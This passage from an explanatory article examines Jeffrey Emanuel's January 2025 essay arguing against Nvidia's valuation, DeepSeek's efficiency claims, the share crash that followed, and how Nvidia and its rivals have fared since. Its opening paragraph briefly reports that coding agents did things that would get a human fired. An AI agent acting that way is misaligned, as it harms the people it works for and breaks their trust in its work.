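Engineers outside his circle have more general doubts. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, contrasts LLMs with compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. A compiler translates faithfully, while an LLM will probably write different code if it gets the same request twice. So even an excellent plan doesn't determine what the program will do, and tests and reviews matter much more than they would if agents translated plans as faithfully as compilers translate code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes agents doing things that would get a human fired immediately, and, like Emanuel, responded by running many more agents.

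## The January 2025 Nvidia essay and the market's reaction

On Friday 24 January 2025, Emanuel told a friend at a hedge fund why he thought Nvidia would soon stop beating the market. DeepSeek, a small Chinese AI company, had released a model called R1 four days earlier, and nobody on Wall Street seemed to have noticed. Emanuel started writing the Nvidia essay that afternoon and finished it in one sitting, early on Saturday. According to the MarketWatch profile copied on SemiWiki, he put the essay on the website of his YouTube transcript tool, then shared it on Value Investors Club, Reddit and X.

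In the essay, as saved on Readwise, Emanuel says he had twice won the Value Investors Club prize for the best idea, once for recommending a stock with the ticker TMS and once for shorting PDH. These are his most checkable claims about his investing, since anyone can look up how the two stocks performed afterward. He also says he spent about ten years as a generalist analyst. He says he had studied deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, since 2010, a more cautious date than the 1998 he gave MarketWatch.

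### What Nvidia's customers were paying for

Emanuel agreed with Nvidia's admirers about the importance of AI, which he expected to change nearly every part of the economy within ten years, but he doubted that one company would keep most of the profit. He pointed out that the Wright brothers invented the aeroplane, yet the businesses descended from their company are together worth less than $10 billion.

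He began with gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. Nvidia's was about 75 percent overall and, by his estimate, above 90 percent on its best data centre chips. As a generalist analyst would, he compared this with another industry: makers of DRAM, ordinary computer memory, average around 20 percent, although only three big companies make it. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, sold the same raw computing power for roughly half the price, so customers had to be paying Nvidia for something else.

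Emanuel's experience as a programmer helped him identify Nvidia's advantages. Nvidia's drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a chip, worked reliably on Linux, while AMD's were notorious for crashing. The best specialists wrote their code in CUDA, Nvidia's software layer for programming its chips. Nvidia also had the fastest interconnects, the links that let thousands of chips train one model together, because it had bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2019. The profits from these advantages paid for research that kept Nvidia ahead.

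### How rivals could take the profit

Emanuel then looked for a way around each of Nvidia's advantages. The start-up Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. The chip has about 57 times the area of Nvidia's H100, which greatly reduces the amount of data that has to travel between chips. Groq, another start-up, makes chips that only run trained models, but run them very fast.

Emanuel was more worried about Nvidia's biggest customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others were designing their own AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, would make theirs too. An H100 sold for close to $40,000, so at a 90 percent margin it cost about $4,000 to make. If Amazon's chip costs the same to make and does half the work, two of them can replace an H100 for $8,000. Designing the chip might cost $2 billion, which adds $5,000 per chip when spread over 400,000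 chips, about the number Amazon was installing for the AI company Anthropic. The pair would then cost $18,000, still less than half the price of an H100. Emanuel told MarketWatch that he became convinced when he realised that all the big customers were designing their own chips.

CUDA was under pressure from tools such as OpenAI's Triton and Google's JAX, which let programmers write code once and run it on chips from several makers. Emanuel compared this with the 1980s, when the best software was written by hand in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. Compilers later became good enough that hardly anyone wrote assembly by hand. He also expected LLMs to translate CUDA code for rival chips within a year or two.

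### DeepSeek and the 45-fold figure

These threats had been building for years. The new one was DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models roughly matched the best American ones. Emanuel wrote that, by some measurements, DeepSeek had trained them about 45 times more efficiently, in terms of computing used, than other leading models were trained. He took the figure from numbers circulating online, which he was "perfectly willing to believe" were roughly right.

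The savings claimed for V3 were probably too high. Emanuel's own cost figures, just over $5 million for V3 and more than $100 million for an American model, make V3 about 20 times cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that V3 took about a tenth of the computing of comparable models, which is impressive but less than a quarter of the claimed saving. The $5 million was also only part of the total cost. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called it a very narrow portion and put DeepSeek's hardware spending over the years at well above $500 million.

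The number's meaning changed as people repeated it. Bankless told listeners that DeepSeek reportedly matched GPT-4 while "operating at only 1/45th the cost", which describes running a model, not training it. Emanuel judged running costs by DeepSeek's prices, which were about 95 percent below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Willison found that R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1, OpenAI's comparable model. Low prices don't prove efficiency, however, and SemiAnalysis reported a few months later that DeepSeek kept its prices down largely by making users wait many seconds for an answer to begin.

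Emanuel's long explanation of DeepSeek's methods is a good popular account, but it has at least two mistakes, both of which make DeepSeek look cheaper than it was. He wrote that most Western labs trained with 32-bit numbers, which made DeepSeek's 8-bit numbers look like a fourfold saving in memory, but 16-bit training was already common. He also misunderstood what V3's design saves. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable values set in training, but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. He concluded that two gaming cards costing under $2,000 could hold the part in use. But that part changes with each word or piece of a word the model processes, so the computer needs quick access to all 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and the two cards hold 48.

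### What the shares were worth

In his interview, Emanuel objected to a multiple of 30 because he expected Nvidia's high profits to be short-lived. The company in the earlier example earned $10 a share for two years and then $4, and buyers would pay $60 a share once earnings fell to $4. Even with a third year at $10 and no discounting, a share is worth 30 + 60 = $90, compared with $300 at a multiple of 30. Earnings would have to stay at $10 for 24 years for a share to be worth $300.

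In the essay itself, he compared Nvidia's share price with its sales. The shares traded at about 20 times expected 2025 sales, and he asked what would happen if growth came in at 85 percent instead of over 100, or gross margin at 70 percent instead of 75. Suppose sales start at 100 and operating profit is 60 percent of sales. If sales double, profit is 120. If sales grow by 85 percent and the margin drops by five points, profit is 185 × 0.55, or about 102. These two fairly small shortfalls would therefore leave profit 15 percent lower.

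But his figures aren't quite consistent. He put Ford's $40 billion at 1.1 percent of Nvidia's market value, which makes Nvidia worth about $3.6 trillion. At 20 times sales, that implies sales of $180 billion, only about 40 percent more than the year before. By his own numbers, the price didn't depend on sales doubling again in 2025.

Emanuel ended by listing five threats to Nvidia and judging that the chance of at least one succeeding "seems high". This is easy to accept, since five independent threats with a one in five chance each would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one success. He had much less evidence for his claim that the stock market wasn't pricing in any of them. Even if a threat succeeds, the shares may not be a bad purchase if the whole market for Nvidia's products grows fast enough.

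### From 35 readers to a record loss

On Saturday morning 35 people were reading the essay. By that night 1,500 were reading it at once, and the traffic crashed the site at one point. The investors Chamath Palihapitiya, who had 1.8 million followers on X, and Naval Ravikant, who had 2.6 million, had shared it there, and a Dropbox executive's thread pointing to it got over 13 million views.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares opened about 12.5 percent down and kept falling. By the close, the company had lost $593 billion, about a sixth of its value. Emanuel spent that week on calls with hedge funds. He raised his consulting rate to $500 an hour, then doubled it when his calendar filled up. He told MarketWatch that he had never held a short position in Nvidia.

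### Did the essay cause the fall?

The timing is the best argument that the essay moved the market. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost on 26 December and released R1 on 20 January, yet Nvidia's shares rose that week, even as Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, talked about DeepSeek on 23 January. The shares crashed on the first trading day after the essay. Bloomberg's Matt Levine, who writes a widely read finance column, called the essay a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever", but he attributed the claim that it was an important catalyst to online chatter.

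DeepSeek was also becoming much better known during the same days. S&P Global describes a delayed reaction to V3, which investors began to take seriously once R1 was out and Americans were downloading DeepSeek's app. Three days before its profile of Emanuel, MarketWatch ran *This man wiped $600 billion off Nvidia's valuation*, in which Adinolfi held Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's co-founder, mostly responsible. The two stories can both be right, because the essay was one way investors heard about DeepSeek. That also makes the effects of the essay and of DeepSeek very hard to separate, and no published trading data do so.

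Emanuel himself guessed that many Nvidia employees had read the essay and then sold shares they had held for years, because San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, had more people reading it on Saturday night than any other city. This is speculation. San Jose is a large city where many people work for other technology companies, and even if 1,500 employees had each sold $1 million of stock, the total would have been 0.04 percent of Nvidia's value. Nvidia's quarter had also ended the day before the crash, and many companies stop at least some of their staff from trading between the end of a quarter and the announcement of its results.

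The essay probably added to the selling, since it gave a detailed argument to the people who could act on it over a weekend. DeepSeek's news would very likely have lowered Nvidia's share price without the essay, though perhaps not by as much or on that day.

### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

The price fall shows that other people sold, but it doesn't show whether Emanuel was right about Nvidia's future. Nvidia responded by praising DeepSeek and said that inference "requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs", its AI chips. Models like R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes far more computing than a quick reply. Emanuel had explained this at length in the essay's case for buying the shares.

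Others objected more broadly that cheaper AI could increase total demand for computing. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had invoked the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it gets cheaper. Emanuel had seen this with his own scanning tool, for which he used more computing as prices fell. The same article noted that Nvidia had less of an edge in inference than in training, so growing demand might still have gone to its rivals.

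Emanuel had suggested that demand for computing should "naively" be divided by 25 or 30. Epoch AI later estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for inference was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, growth would offset a one-off 30-fold saving in about a year and a half. Emanuel mentioned this objection in the essay and granted that there was "some truth" to it, but he seems to have given it too little weight.

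### Nvidia's record since

Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so it almost matches the calendar year Emanuel was writing about. *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a financial profile, gives the year's sales, and the newsletter Classical Investor gives their growth and a later market value. The quarterly figures come from Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026.

| Measure | In or implied by the essay | Since then |
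|---|---|---|
| Sales for 2025 | about $180 billion | $215.9 billion |
| Sales growth | a worry if only 85% | 65% in fiscal 2026, 103% in the year to the latest quarter |
| Gross margin | 75%, perhaps falling to 70% | 74.8% in the latest quarter |
| Market value | about $3.6 trillion | $5.0 trillion in 2026 |

Growth in fiscal 2026 was lower than the figure Emanuel had worried about, and the shares still rose. An investor who shorted Nvidia just before the essay and held the position until the company was worth $5.0 trillion would have lost about 40 percent of the amount sold. An investor who shorted it after Monday's crash and held to the same point would have lost about two thirds.

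Investors did come to share part of his view. They paid 51 times past earnings for Nvidia shares in January 2025 and about 38 times when Classical Investor wrote. By August 2026 the price was 18.4 times expected earnings, less than for AMD or Broadcom. *NVIDIA Corporation* called the shares expensive only "on the durability of those earnings", which was Emanuel's point about multiples. But he was wrong about how earnings would change in the meantime. They more than doubled in the year to October 2026.

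Nvidia's latest results gave the sceptics slightly more support. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises the filing, in which Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the next quarter, close to the 70 percent that Emanuel had asked about. It also forecast revenue of $130 billion, up 12 percent, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. According to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), the shares fell about 13 percent after the announcement, when an accounting investigation and leadership changes were also in the news. Nvidia's market value would have to fall 28 percent from $5.0 trillion to return to its level before the essay.

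### Customers' chips and CUDA

Emanuel's argument about customers' own chips has held up best. He described Google as keeping its TPU chips for itself, but The Primer Desk quotes a filing in which Google's parent, Alphabet, reports revenue from selling TPU systems and agreements to supply more, mostly in 2027. So Google, one of Nvidia's big customers, now competes with it as a supplier.

Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with some effect. In the latest quarter it sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion to everyone else. The published growth rates imply that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71 percent in a year, while the rest nearly tripled. Purchases by hyperscalers, which have their own chips, are growing more slowly than those by other customers, but they are still rising substantially. The split is imprecise because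 hyperscalers can also rent Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies.

CUDA's position has changed less than Emanuel expected. In November 2025, Naked Capitalism (2025) judged that no alternative matched its maturity and breadth. In August 2026, Advisor Perspectives (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 70 to 90 percent and reported that the company was raising server prices by more than 15 percent after memory prices rose. Nvidia would have had trouble passing on the higher cost if it were losing its hold on customers.

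Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, offers a possible reason in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that the largest gains come from designing the model, the low-level code and the chip together, and that Nvidia's advantage was never really about CUDA. DeepSeek designed its models for Nvidia's chips, he says, and TPUs struggle to run them. If he is right, even an LLM that translates CUDA code perfectly would solve only part of the problem, and DeepSeek, the essay's main evidence against Nvidia, would also have tied itself closely to Nvidia's hardware.

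Emanuel expected the start-ups to lower expectations for Nvidia's growth over two to three years, and that period has not quite ended. The company's commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, and much of that could turn into losses if customers cut back. So far, though, the essay has been poor advice for anyone who shorted the stock when it came out and has held the position since.

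### Emanuel's next target

Emanuel doesn't appear to have published a verdict on his Nvidia forecast. His closest comment came in March 2025 and was about CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and was about to go public. In TechRadar's *Is CoreWeave another WeWork?*, he calls it "a much better short than NVDA ever was" if it went public at over $30 billion. When the expected value dropped to about $25 billion, he said that was still at least $20 billion too high. He compared CoreWeave to WeWork, the office rental company that collapsed after failing to go public. CoreWeave has not collapsed so far, and in November 2026 it was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest systems.
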